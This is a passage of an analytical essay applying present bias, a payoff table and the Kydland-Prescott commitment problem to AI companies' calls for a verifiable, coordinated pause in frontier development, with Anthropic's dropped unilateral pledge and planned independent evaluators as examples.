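People who ask to be bound usually have some idea of what they would otherwise do. A company that foresaw its own present bias would want to be bound whether or not its rivals were. Anthropic did nearly the opposite when it dropped its unilateral pledge in February and then asked in June for an arrangement that would include others. Its request is therefore poor evidence that it foresaw present bias.

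Companies' support for a future brake fits naive present bias better, because it requires almost no sacrifice today and a naive company sincerely expects to use the brake. Only the company's behaviour once the brake exists would show whether that expectation was right.

A plain race is the simplest explanation for the insistence on including rivals. In the earlier race example, pausing was worth 4 to a company if its rivals paused too. The kind of rule needed depends on what the company would get by carrying on while its rivals paused, a value not given in the example.

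| Payoff from carrying on while rivals pause | What the company does if it knows that they have paused | What would make a joint pause hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pauses, because 4 is better than 2 | Reliable verification |
| 6 | Carries on, because 6 is better than 4 | Verification and a penalty above 2 |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as the second case. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if others verifiably did, which puts it in the first case. But it also worries about a bad actor jumping ahead in secret, which suggests that it thinks some rivals may be in the second. If so, the agreement needs penalties as well as a way for everybody to see what the others are doing.

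In the second case, the race includes Kydland and Prescott's problem. A company that promises to pause if its rivals pause first will want to break the promise once they have. The rivals can foresee this, so they won't pause, even though everyone would be better off if they all paused. The demand for verification and binding rules fits this account well. But it does not show that the companies' earlier promises failed for the same reason, since a company that would never pause alone has no such promise to break.

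Under the Kydland-Prescott argument, a company would also bind itself first if doing so made its rivals more likely to follow. None of these requests includes an offer to go first. The companies may believe that a unilateral commitment would not influence anybody, as Karnofsky argued about Anthropic's pledge. Or they may have learned this since 2023, in which case their move from unilateral to conditional promises is a response to changed circumstances.

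The companies have also given up little so far by making these requests. A company that promises to pause if every leading developer in several countries verifiably does so gives up little while that condition remains unlikely. Competitors can use published perplexity figures, so publishing them is a sacrifice, but a small one. Letting outsiders in would be a larger sacrifice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. If those evaluators could report a breach without the company's permission, Anthropic would find it harder to break a promise quietly, even before its rivals agreed to anything.
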